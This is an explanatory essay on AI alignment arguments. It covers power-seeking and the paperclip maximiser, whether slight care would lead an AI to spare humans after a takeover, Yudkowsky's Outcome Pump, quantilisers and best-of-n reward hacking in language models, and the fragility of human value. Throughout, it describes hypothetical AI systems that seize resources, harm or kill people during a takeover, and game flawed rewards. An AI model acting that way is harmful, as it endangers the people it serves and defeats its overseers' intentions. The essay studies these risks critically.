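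A resource can be useful without being worth the risk or effort of taking it. Money helps with nearly everybody's plans, yet few people rob banks. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments that AI systems will seek power because it is useful. In the paperclip story, the third condition has to address this difficulty. Nobody can stop or punish the machine, so it loses very little by taking things.

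### The Riemann hypothesis and goals nobody would choose

In an older story than the paperclip maximiser, an AI's goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof is just text, so this goal seems to need no materials, unlike making paperclips, but searching for a proof takes computation, and computers need matter and energy. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that it "possibly" began with him.

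In 2001, Yudkowsky saw two ways this story could happen. In the first, a machine that cared about people might not look far enough ahead to notice that dismantling the Solar System would hurt them. He thought this unlikely, since a machine able to dismantle the Solar System would be intelligent enough to notice, and programmers would have seen many smaller mistakes of the same type in the laboratory. The machine could also check how many grams of matter a plan would affect, and think longer about plans that affect a lot.

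The other way was to make the proof the machine's only ultimate goal, which Yudkowsky called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof so that somebody can read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. A machine given only the proof as its goal lacks this context. Yudkowsky thought that people who wanted to keep AI under control commonly made less obvious versions of the mistake, taking something they valued as a means to other things and proposing it as the machine's final goal.

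His diagnosis also helps answer the objection that nobody would build a paperclip maximiser, a point the story's defenders accept. The older wiki article says that paperclips make a good illustration partly because such a goal is very unlikely to be implemented, and because they carry little emotional weight. The goal could just as well be curing cancer. In an example of Soares's that he and Benson-Tilsen repeat, a machine told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments, or cover the planet with robotic laboratories, harming everything that lives there.

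This is a fair reply, but it replaces a silly goal with a sensible one, and people usually give more instructions with a sensible goal. A hospital would surely tell its machine not to kidnap patients. The argument then depends on what the hospital forgets to mention, or on Yudkowsky's worry that training might not produce the intended goal.

A second objection is that a factory's owners could ask for a thousand paperclips instead of as many as possible. Yudkowsky had considered a similar case in 2001 and noted that once a machine has reached a goal that no later event can undo, its own survival has no value to it. He expected such a machine to fall idle, get stuck on some leftover subgoal or act at random.

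Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has reached it. Suppose it has made and counted the clips and is 99.9999 per cent sure that the number is right. A vast array of better sensors might raise this to 99.99999 per cent. The gain is only nine chances in ten million, but if the machine gives no weight to anything else, even this gain is worth all the resources it can get.

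The factory could therefore tell the machine to accept any plan with, say, at least a 99 per cent chance of success. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it is safe, because building a second, powerful machine that maximises the chance of success would also be an acceptable plan. The rule does permit this, but it also permits running an ordinary factory for an afternoon, and it gives the machine no reason to prefer the dangerous plan. A bounded goal therefore seems much safer than an unbounded one, though it does not guarantee safety. Later researchers tried adding penalties for side effects.

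### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and call the machine indifferent to a region if its utility is the same whatever happens there. They prove that every optimal plan takes something from such a region if the machine can do so without a net loss of resources and if those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. The theorem, which they note is easy to prove, doesn't show that the machine takes everything.

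The Bit Universe example goes further. Each region is a row of bits. The machine can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to switch a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible. Suppose its own region starts as 0000, the human region is 1010, and people like it that way.

If the machine gives the human region no weight, it burns all four human bits and uses the energy to turn its own region into 1111. If each 1 in the human region counts for a quarter as much as one of its own, it does the same, because every human bit is still worth more as fuel. If each human 1 counts double, the machine burns some of its own bits and turns the human region into 1111. People then keep their bits but lose the pattern 1010. A machine that cares about a region will improve it by its own standards, which may differ from those of the people who live there.

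The paper uses the model to answer critics who expected a powerful machine to leave people alone. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are too abundant to fight over. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that finding more energy elsewhere is no reason to leave the Earth's energy behind. Each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million more in plants and other living matter. The machine would leave this energy alone only if collecting it took more resources than it yielded. Other critics expected machines to trade with people. In the model, machines trade as long as trade brings in more than force would.

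The model assumes a machine that finds the best possible plan, which no real machine can do. The paper acknowledges this and claims only that a sufficiently capable machine would probably take the resources if it could work out how.

### Would slight care be enough?

So far the machine has given people either no weight or a fixed amount for each bit. A simpler example shows how much the form of its care matters. Suppose a machine divides all resources between people, who get a share *h*, and paperclips, which get 1 − *h*. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines such a machine's utility as linear in paperclips, so the trillionth clip is worth as much as the first. Its utility is then 1 − *h*, which is highest when people get nothing.

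If the maximiser also gives people a weight *e*, its utility becomes (1 − *h*) + *e* × *h*, where *h* is the share of resources that goes to people. Moving one per cent of resources from paperclips to people lowers the first term by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01 × *e*. If *e* is less than one, every such move reduces utility, so people still get nothing, even at a weight of 0.999.

The result changes if each extra paperclip is worth less than the one before. One such utility function is log(1 − *h*) + *e* × log(*h*). A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its quantity doubles, so a party that has little gains a lot from a small addition. Moving a small amount of resources to people gains *e*/*h* in utility per unit moved and loses 1/(1 − *h*). Utility is highest when the gain and loss are equal, which gives *h* = *e*/(1 + *e*).

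| Weight on people | People's share, linear utility | People's share, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| One millionth | nothing | about one millionth |
| One half | nothing | one third |
| 2 | everything | two thirds |

A millionth of the Sun's output is more generous than it sounds. It would be about 2,200 times the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, which intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. However, this outcome follows largely from the use of a logarithm, which makes a share of zero infinitely bad, so any positive weight ensures that people get something.

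Slight care can also be enough for a machine that is linear in paperclips to spare the Earth, if that care takes the form of a fixed bonus for leaving the Earth alone. If the paperclips it could make with all the Sun's light are worth 1 in total, leaving the Earth its sunlight means giving up about 0.45 billionths. A bonus of one billionth is therefore enough for the machine to spare the Earth, but a bonus of one ten-billionth is too small. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a result of this type. If using a region's resources would gain the machine more elsewhere than the most it could care about the region, every best plan takes something from that region. Their theorem shows which quantities to compare, but not how much a real machine would care.

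Paul Christiano, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued on LessWrong in 2023 that a machine that had seized control might well be kind enough to spare people. By kindness he meant only some respect for the preferences of weaker beings that already exist. People have a little of this, along with many other wants, and most would give up a tiny fraction of their wealth to avoid wiping out another civilisation. A machine that learned from human behaviour might also end up with many wants, and Christiano saw no good reason to rule out confidently that it would give even a trillionth of its concern to people. In April that year he estimated a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, but only an 11 per cent chance that most people would die from one within ten years of powerful AI.

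Soares replied that there are many ways to care slightly about something like people, and few of them involve leaving real people free to live as they choose. A machine might have a slight preference for human conversation and use its millionth to run programs that produce more of the conversation it likes. Calling *h* the people's share in the formula above obscures this difficulty, because *h* is the share for whatever the machine's small concern favours. Hibbard faced the same difficulty with smiles, but with far more resources at stake.

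In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky returned to the argument from abundance. He compared the Earth's share of sunlight to about $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and pointed out that Arnault does not give strangers $77 just because he can afford to. The analogy works well against Tipler but less well against Christiano, who never claimed that abundance was enough without some care for humans. Plenty of rich people would pay $77 to save a stranger's life if they cared even slightly.

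In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use the version of the paperclip story in which nobody chooses the goal. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems by training them and cannot specify what the systems will end up wanting. Evolution, for example, shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's wants to be at least as far from what it was trained for. Happy, free people would almost certainly not be the best way to satisfy those wants, so the superintelligence would use the Earth for something else.

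The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book, objected that it blurs the difference between an AI that is imperfectly aligned and one that tries to disempower humanity. He argued that training may well fail to produce exactly the intended goal, but that a goal close to it could still include a good deal of concern for people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended Christiano's position soon after the book appeared. He thought that even a small motive to keep people alive could stop a machine from killing them merely to expand its industry, because sparing them would take so few of its resources. But he treated deaths during the takeover as a separate danger. At that stage people might still be able to fight back or build a rival machine, so sparing them could make the takeover fail, and a machine that gave people only a millionth of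 its concern would not accept that risk.

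## The Outcome Pump: a rescue specified by distance

A goal can be entirely about a person and still leave out almost everything that matters about her. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine being in a wheelchair while their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and nobody is close enough to hear a shout. The only help is a pocket device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs.

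Unlike the usual genie, the pump has no mind. Yudkowsky opens with a quotation from the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to write wishes in which a malicious genie could find no loopholes. Their wish for immortality asks, among other things, for protection from any illness that causes pain or disability for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. A malicious genie could still inflict fifteen days of agony every year. Yudkowsky argues that the pump is just as dangerous as such a genie, even though it has no malice.

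### How the device works

The user gives each outcome a reset probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, with the pump set to reset time 99 per cent of the time after heads and 1 per cent of the time after tails. Half of all tosses come up heads, but only one in a hundred of those survives, while 99 in a hundred of the tails survive. The user will therefore see tails with odds of 99 to 1. The general rule is:

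weight of an outcome = its ordinary probability × (1 − its reset probability)

The odds between any two outcomes are the ratio of their weights.

A user can also set the pump to get as much of something as possible. Yudkowsky imagines a mysterious machine that spits out money, and a pump that resets with a probability of 99.999999 per cent if the machine produces $10 and 99.99999 per cent if it produces $100. Both outcomes usually lead to a reset, but the $100 outcome is ten times as likely to avoid one.

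The pump has scanners and some pattern-matching software but doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, and the software picks out the rest of her body. The user then sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly increasing its distance from where the building used to be.

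Distance from the building is usually a good proxy for the mother's safety, because people who have got away from a fire are mostly safer than those still inside. But an explosion can move her away from the building without making her safer. The wish also gave no weight to preserving the building or protecting the neighbours and the user.

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button. Every wish includes a reset probability of nearly 1 for any future in which the user presses it, which should rule out anything very upsetting. In the story, the user has barely started to reach for the button when a burning beam falls and kills them. Pressing the button is only a proxy for regret, and a dead user cannot press it. The signs of human agreement in Hibbard's later design had a similar weakness.

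### Why another clause leaves another gap

The obvious repair is to forbid explosions, so Yudkowsky has the user add a clause that almost always resets time if the building's materials spread over too large a volume. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky also imagines a longer wish that rules out the walls crumbling, which would leave the building with no boundaries for her to be inside, and rules out a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire.

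Each clause forbids an event, but the user objects to the event only because of what it leads to. People work out that blowing up a burning building with their mother inside is a bad idea when the question arises, by foreseeing that she would die and not wanting her to. Someone who writes that judgement into the wish records one answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the next case needs another clause. Yudkowsky compares this to programming a calculator by listing sums one at a time instead of programming it to add.

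The user could instead wish for the mother to go on living, which is what they care about. This wish is much better, but she might survive with terrible burns, or be so frightened by the way she is rescued that she never recovers. She might also end up alive and well on a desert island, cut off from everyone she knows. The rescue could harm others too. Most people would accept the death of the family dog if a car hit it as it ran to alert a fireman, though they would prefer the dog to live. Yudkowsky then asks whether they would accept the death of a convicted murderer, and whether it matters if the murderer dies trying to save the mother. He also asks whether her life would be worth the loss of every copy and every memory of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor, and whether the answer changes if she has eighteen months to live.

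If we could just add up the values of these considerations, the wish might still be fairly short, because twenty considerations would need only twenty numbers, one for each. But the murderer's case suggests that they interact, because his death seems less bad if he chose the risk. In the worst case, where the value of each consideration depends on all the others, twenty yes-or-no considerations would need a separate judgement for each of 1,048,576 combinations. Human values surely have more structure than that, though nobody has managed to write it down.

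Yudkowsky also explains why the danger is hard to see beforehand. A person asked to get someone's mother out of a building might help or might pretend not to hear, but it would never occur to them to blow the building up. People don't consider plans they find horrible, so a wish sounds safer than it is. In his one real example, some early biologists expected that selection in favour of small groups would lead animals to restrain their breeding, the solution the biologists would have used themselves. When experimenters enforced this selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, and ate immature females in particular.

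### Three kinds of genie

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds: those to whom one can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. He puts the Outcome Pump in the second kind. Wishing is unnecessary with a genie of the first kind, because it already shares the values that led to the wish and could act on them.

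Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". By size he means algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. A description of every judgement a person would make has a finite length, since a brain is finite, but it could still be very long. Ranking every possible outcome as the wisher would requires all of this information, whether it is in the wish or already in the genie. In May 2024, during a dispute over whether the essay had predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, Yudkowsky added a note saying that its point was the complexity of what a superintelligence would need to want.

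The claim about the full specification is easier to accept than the claim that no smaller wish is safe. A wish only has to rank correctly the outcomes that have a real chance of occurring. For a fire in an ordinary street, that might take a few dozen clauses. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can tell beforehand which values a particular rescue will involve, especially when the wish covers a longer time or a wider area. A genie that could throw the mother out of the Solar System would have many more outcomes to choose from than a fire brigade. How much a wish can safely omit therefore depends on how far the genie's choice strays from what usually happens.

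### What was likely anyway

Readers of the essay later objected that the pump reruns events rather than searching every possible outcome for the one that scores highest. They argued that a wish changes the odds, but that people start out much more likely to escape a burning building with a fireman's help than by the force of an explosion.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the pump the mother has a 1 in 100 chance of an ordinary rescue and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an explosion that throws her clear. The pump always resets time if she stays inside and never resets it after the explosion, because the explosion takes her furthest. The odds of a rescue versus an explosion then depend on how often the pump resets time after an ordinary rescue.

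| Reset probability after a rescue | Weight of rescue | Weight of explosion | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 to 1 for rescue |
| 0.9999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | even |
| 0.999999 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 100 to 1 for explosion |

In every row, the explosion satisfies the wish better than an ordinary rescue does, but it becomes the likely result only when the pump rejects nearly all ordinary rescues. The harm therefore comes from the strength of the selection as well as the wording of the wish.

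Yudkowsky's settings for the money machine are mild by this standard, because an outcome's chance of survival rises only in proportion to the payout. If the same rule applied to distance, and a fireman took the mother 50 metres away while an explosion threw her 500, the explosion would have a tenfold advantage, as in the top row. To reach the bottom row, the chance of survival would have to rise with the sixth power of distance. Yudkowsky says only that the reset probability falls as distance increases, so we can't tell from the story which of these the user chose.

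The Regret Button also helps more than the story suggests. Suppose it always works, and one explosion in a thousand kills the user before they can press it. The explosion's weight then falls from one in a million to one in a billion, and an ordinary rescue is favored 10 to 1 even in the bottom row. Strong enough selection would still make the explosion more likely than the rescue.

The objection has limits, because the odds depend on the physical situation when the user presses Enter. If every fire crew is half an hour away and the pump measures distance after one minute, an ordinary rescue may be less likely than an explosion. The pump also responds only to what its scanners register. A faulty reading that placed the mother a kilometre away would satisfy the wish even if she were still in the fire, and such faults may be more common than explosions that throw people clear.

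Weak selection can also do harm when the bad outcome is fairly common. Suppose the user wishes only for the mother to be outside, so the pump resets time if and only if she is inside. If she has a 1 in 100 chance of rescue, as before, and a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal fall from a window, she would ordinarily get out only 1.5 per cent of the time. The pump makes each way of leaving the building about 67 times as likely, so she falls to her death about one time in three. The window is a better example than the gas main because the pump needs no extreme setting to produce the fall.

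### Quantilisers

This arithmetic is also the basis of a proposed AI design that Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called a *quantiliser*. Taylor described it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random according to the original weights. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

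Call the trusted probability of an action D(a) and the quantiliser's probability Q(a). The quantiliser gives every action below the cut-off a probability of zero. It divides the probabilities of the rest by *q* so that they again add up to 1, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets somewhat less. In every case, Q(a) is at most D(a)/*q*. Now let C(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative and which the stated goal may ignore completely. Multiplying by C(a) and adding over all actions gives:

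expected harm of the quantiliser = Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(a) × C(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of choosing an action at random from the trusted distribution. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much. The proof doesn't depend on how the goal ranks the actions, so the limit holds however badly someone wrote the goal.

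For example, imagine 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which does 1,000 units of damage while the others do none. Someone who picks at random does 1 unit of damage on average. If the goal ranks the disastrous plan first, a maximiser chooses it and does 1,000 units. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans and does 10 units on average, which is exactly the limit.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm serves the stated goal better. If a method chooses some action more than 1/*q* times as often as people do, it could exceed that limit, because all the unmentioned harm could lie in that action. Even a machine that maximises a mixture of the stated goal and resemblance to human behaviour has this problem, since it will usually settle on a single action. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, points out that such a machine's losses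 can be unlimited when the possible actions form a continuum.

### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The limit on harm is useful only if actions drawn from the trusted distribution do little harm on average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the part the stated goal measures and a hidden part it omits. He assumes that people demonstrating the task lose at most *k* on average through the hidden part. They may forget to mention that a rescuer should not blow up the building, but they rarely blow up buildings themselves. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantiliser's expected true value is at least its expected score on the stated goal minus *k*/*q*.

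This last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose people choose equally often between two actions, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden harm of 1,000. The hidden effects average to zero, so *k* is zero and the formula seems to rule out any hidden loss. But if the harmful action scores slightly better on the stated goal, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 will always choose it and lose 1,000. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats such unbounded effects as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, whose effects could spread very widely.

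The guarantee limits good plans too. If a person would think of a brilliant rescue once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten thousand. Lowering *q* makes the brilliant plan more likely, but it raises the limit on harm by the same factor. A quantiliser is therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well, where a plan from the better end of their usual range would be good enough.

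Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If a machine makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. This makes the limit useless against any harm that only the whole sequence causes, such as a series of trades that crashes a market. Choosing once among complete plans would restore the factor of ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends quantilisation to decisions with many steps and gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. It presents quantilisation as a remedy for extremal Goodhart, the variant that the wind gauge illustrated.

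MIRI also suggested that a quantiliser might avoid the usual objection to satisficing, that the machine could build a powerful maximiser. A quantiliser would build one at most 1/*q* times as often as the people it learned from, so it should rarely do so if those people almost never do.

### From games to language models

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to a robot whose reward reading is wrong in a few places. In their example, the reading is inflated only in the shower. A maximiser that found the shower would stay there. Their quantilising robot first explores everywhere, then picks at random among the places with high readings. If there are many of these and only one is the shower, it will probably pick one where the reward is real.

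Carey tested quantilisers in three simple games, each with a flawed stated goal. In Mountain Car, the player is meant to drive out of a valley to a finishing line as fast as possible, but the stated goal rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot is meant to stay upright and move forward, but the stated goal rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the stated goal was the game's own score, which players can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Agents trained to maximise these goals sat on the right-hand hill in Mountain Car, fell over in Hopper and trapped the ball in Video Pinball.

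The quantilisers learned from the better-scoring human games and beat the maximisers in all three games. In Hopper, the strictest quantiliser, with *q* = 0.01, also did much better than plain imitation of the human players, but in the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory did not predict where the method would help most. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is more than the results support.

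More recent tests use a close relative of quantilisation called best-of-*n*. A language model writes *n* answers to a question, a reward model (a network trained to predict human approval) scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A given answer is at most *n* times as likely to appear among *n* attempts as in a single attempt, so best-of-*n* has the same limit on harm as a quantiliser with *q* = 1/*n*. Increasing *n* strengthens the selection, much as raising the reset probabilities does for the pump.

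*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard with an imperfect reward model inevitably makes the results worse. Its method, HedgeTune, looks for the best strength of selection. In the experiments, this approach did significantly better than ordinary best-of-*n* with little extra computation. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports the same pattern on two sets of mathematics problems and a broad set of exam questions. At large *n*, the reward model's scores were higher but fewer of the answers were correct. The researchers could tell when selection had gone too far because they could check the answers, whereas the user of an Outcome Pump would find out only after pressing Enter.

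## A future without boredom: the claim that value is fragile

In his essay on wishes, Yudkowsky claimed that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. On 29 January 2009, in the Overcoming Bias essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagined a mind that controls the future and has every human value except one.

His conclusion was that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. By metamorals he meant the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals. He said that the claim depended on about three quarters of his earlier posts, and he didn't repeat their arguments. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

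1. Valuable things come about only when a mind that values them acts to create them.
2. Human values have many parts, and for some of these, a future lacking just that one part is worth almost nothing.
3. Those parts come from the particular history of human evolution, and most possible minds would not have them.
4. If the mind that controls the future lacks one of them, nobody has both the wish and the power to restore it.

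Yudkowsky said he would welcome a galactic civilisation whose members had pleasures he couldn't imagine. But he thought wanting such variety was itself a human value, so a future not shaped by human values would be dull rather than wonderfully alien.

The last step assumes that one mind, or one set of values, ends up in charge. A reader commenting on the essay on LessWrong agreed that relentless pursuit of an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. He expected competing agents to produce something more complicated.

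### Three minds with one thing missing

The best known of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom, meaning the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except this one might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. In another example, a mind seeks the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. Conversely, the agent in the last example values everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether such an agent was possible.

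The best example of how losing one value can ruin everything is a future without consciousness, because nobody would be there to benefit from it. The boredom example is easier to reject. One reader replied that he would be happy with a machine removing his capacity for boredom and then replaying his best experience for millions of years. Anyone who thinks pleasure is the only thing worth having should agree with him. The example works for people who already value novelty for its own sake, probably most people, but it gives the others no reason to change their minds.

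### Would an efficient machine get bored anyway?

A natural objection is that any capable mind would feel boredom, because a machine that never tried anything new would miss better options. Yudkowsky replied that efficient machines explore only as much as is useful for their goals, then repeat the best option they have found.

Suppose a machine will run for a million days. Each day it can try a new experience, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or repeat its best experience so far. If that best has quality *b* and *n* days remain, trying something new costs *b* − 1/2 today, on average, and improves each later day by an average of (1 − *b*)²/2. Exploring is therefore worthwhile only while

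(*n* − 1) × (1 − *b*)²/2 > *b* − 1/2

With a million days left, the machine should stop searching when *b* reaches about 0.999, which takes about a thousand days on average. It then spends the other 999,000 days on the same experience. A person might still want a change on day 5,000, even knowing that hardly anything better was left to find.

The disagreement came up again in the comments on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a LessWrong post announcing Yudkowsky's 2011 paper of that name. One commenter said that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom when most of the possibilities are still unexplored. Another asked whether this was like saying that optimisers experience hunger if they need to eat to live. A machine that had to invent new technology, or whose surroundings kept changing, would explore for much longer than the one in the example, but it would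 value the variety only for its results.

Human boredom is also selective. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky proposed that people should seek novelty mainly in the middle range of their activities. Nobody needs to tire of breathing or of caring about other minds. A programmer who told a machine only to avoid repetition would therefore get this value wrong too.

In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky said there was a "medium" chance that an evolved alien species would share the human kind of boredom, and a low chance that a paperclip maximiser would. The first estimate fits awkwardly with his conclusion, because if evolved aliens often like novelty, a future that inherited nothing from humanity could still contain something worthwhile. Robin Hanson, who had read all the earlier posts and still disagreed, asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like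 values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky only because people judge it by the values it gave them.

### From inheritance to learning

Yudkowsky aimed his 2011 paper more directly at AI researchers. In the essay he had mostly answered people who were content to let the future go its own way, but in the paper he also answered those who thought a simple design or a single moral value would be enough. He repeated the point, from his essay on wishes, that people overlook plans they would find horrible, and added that they imagine something like a sensible person will interpret the code.

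In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the much shorter version in the conference proceedings, Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was solvable, though not simply. He recommended that a machine learn human values in detail and use them as a starting point for further reflection. This affects how much the boredom example proves, because a machine that learns values from people may make different mistakes from a programmer who leaves one off a list.

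### A telephone number with one wrong digit

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) makes the most memorable comparison, four years after the 2009 essay. It claims that getting a goal system 90 per cent right does not secure 90 per cent of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach somebody who is 90 per cent similar to him.

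A telephone number illustrates what it would mean for value to be fragile. Ninety other numbers differ from a person's ten-digit number by one digit, and none is especially likely to belong to someone like that person. But an almost correct house number may take you next door, and if you lose one number from an address book, the others still work. The comparison doesn't establish whether human values are more like a telephone number or an address book.

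People often conflate three claims here. The first is that human values have many parts, which LessWrong's *Complexity of Value* treats separately from fragility. It supports the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and adventure and novelty. The list ends with "etc.", so Frankena did not claim it was complete. Arbital's *Complexity of value* adds that nobody can settle the matter definitively without first settling what makes a moral claim correct. Some entries may be only means to others. In the LessWrong discussion *On the fragility of values*, for example, one commenter said that people value autonomy only because it helps them reach their goals, and another replied that plenty of people value it for itself.

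The omission claim is that losing one part of human values can ruin the whole. The small-error claim is that a slightly inaccurate copy of human values is about as bad as a copy with a part missing. The boredom example assumes that values have many parts, and it supports the omission claim, at least for readers who agree that removing boredom would ruin the future. It doesn't support the small-error claim, because it removes one value completely and copies the rest perfectly. MIRI's version blurs the difference between the two claims. It begins with a goal system that is 90 per cent right, then describes eliminating a whole dimension of value, and ends with aliens whose setting for boredom is "much lower" than ours, which is neither a missing part nor a small error.

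Leaving out a single value can make a future worthless, even if small errors barely matter. For example, a civilisation might divide its time among ten pursuits, including friendship, discovery and music, with an equal share counted as 1. If the worth of its future is the geometric mean of the ten amounts (the tenth root of their product), equal shares give a worth of 1. If friendship gets nothing, the worth is 0, however much time the others get. But if five pursuits get 0.9 and five get 1.1, the worth is still about 0.995.

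Other critics think more of one value can smoothly make up for less of another. They might prefer an ordinary average, under which losing friendship doesn't reduce overall value if the other pursuits get its time. Real choices give this view some support. People move away from friends to do work they love, and few would call a life without adventure worthless. But these choices usually involve having less of something, which is different from a whole civilisation having none of it for ever. Even under the geometric mean, small losses in one pursuit are easy to make up elsewhere.

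### Generated faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, disputed the step from omissions to small errors. She observed that one could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She showed eight computer-generated faces that she had not cherry-picked, and remembered only one bad failure, a face made of neon green goo. She wrote that a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose.

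Grace guessed that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. She was only partly right, because Hibbard's 2001 plan already used a learned recogniser, and Yudkowsky had attacked it for what the recogniser might learn. But her argument doesn't depend on the history. She could not describe a value system that was close enough to human values to result from extensive training, yet would be disastrous to act on. She asked whether it would have a slightly different concept of justice, or care slightly too much about satisfaction compared with joy. If a machine learned her values as well as existing programs had learned faces, she thought it might well carry them out better than she did. She treated the danger that a machine might only pretend to have the intended goal as a separate issue.

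The usual answer is that generating a typical face is easier than what a superintelligence would have to do. A face generator produces pictures like the ones it learned from. A machine that used a learned measure of value to plan the future would search for whatever scored highest, which might be the equivalent of the noise that image classifiers label as a smiling person. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, also argued that the gap between human values and a machine's could be larger than people commonly acknowledge.

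The ten pursuits can supply the kind of case Grace asked for. Suppose a machine learns only from societies in which every pursuit gets between 0.9 and 1.1. In that range the ordinary average is never more than about half a per cent from the geometric mean, so the machine might learn the average instead. Suppose it also counts music 1 per cent too highly. Its judgements of these societies are still within 1 per cent of the truth. But when it looks for the best possible society, these small errors lead it to give all the time to music, which scores 1.01 while equal shares score only 1.001. The true worth of the all-music society is 0, because the other nine pursuits get no time.

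Some small errors do much less damage. If the machine correctly learns the geometric mean but gives friendship a tenth too little weight, the society it ranks highest loses less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the true worth. The important thing is for the machine to learn that music can't replace friendship, but data from ordinary societies may contain very little evidence of this. Researchers later proved theorems about when leaving something out of an objective causes large losses.

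This answer works well against Grace if the machine maximises a learned score and nobody can correct it. It is much weaker if the machine makes the kinds of plans that sensible people make, which is closer to what a face generator does. Grace also doubted that businesses would want full maximisers if these were hard to use without causing great destruction. Her analogy with faces is less reassuring, however, because anybody can spot a missing nose, but people often can't tell whether a plan for society would turn out well, so they may approve a bad one during training.

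### Differences between people

Grace also pointed out that people's values differ, and probably would even after much reflection. One person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore span a range, and an AI whose values fell within it need not be worse than some other person deciding the future. Values also change over time. People today reject many of their ancestors' values, but few think the present is worthless as a result.

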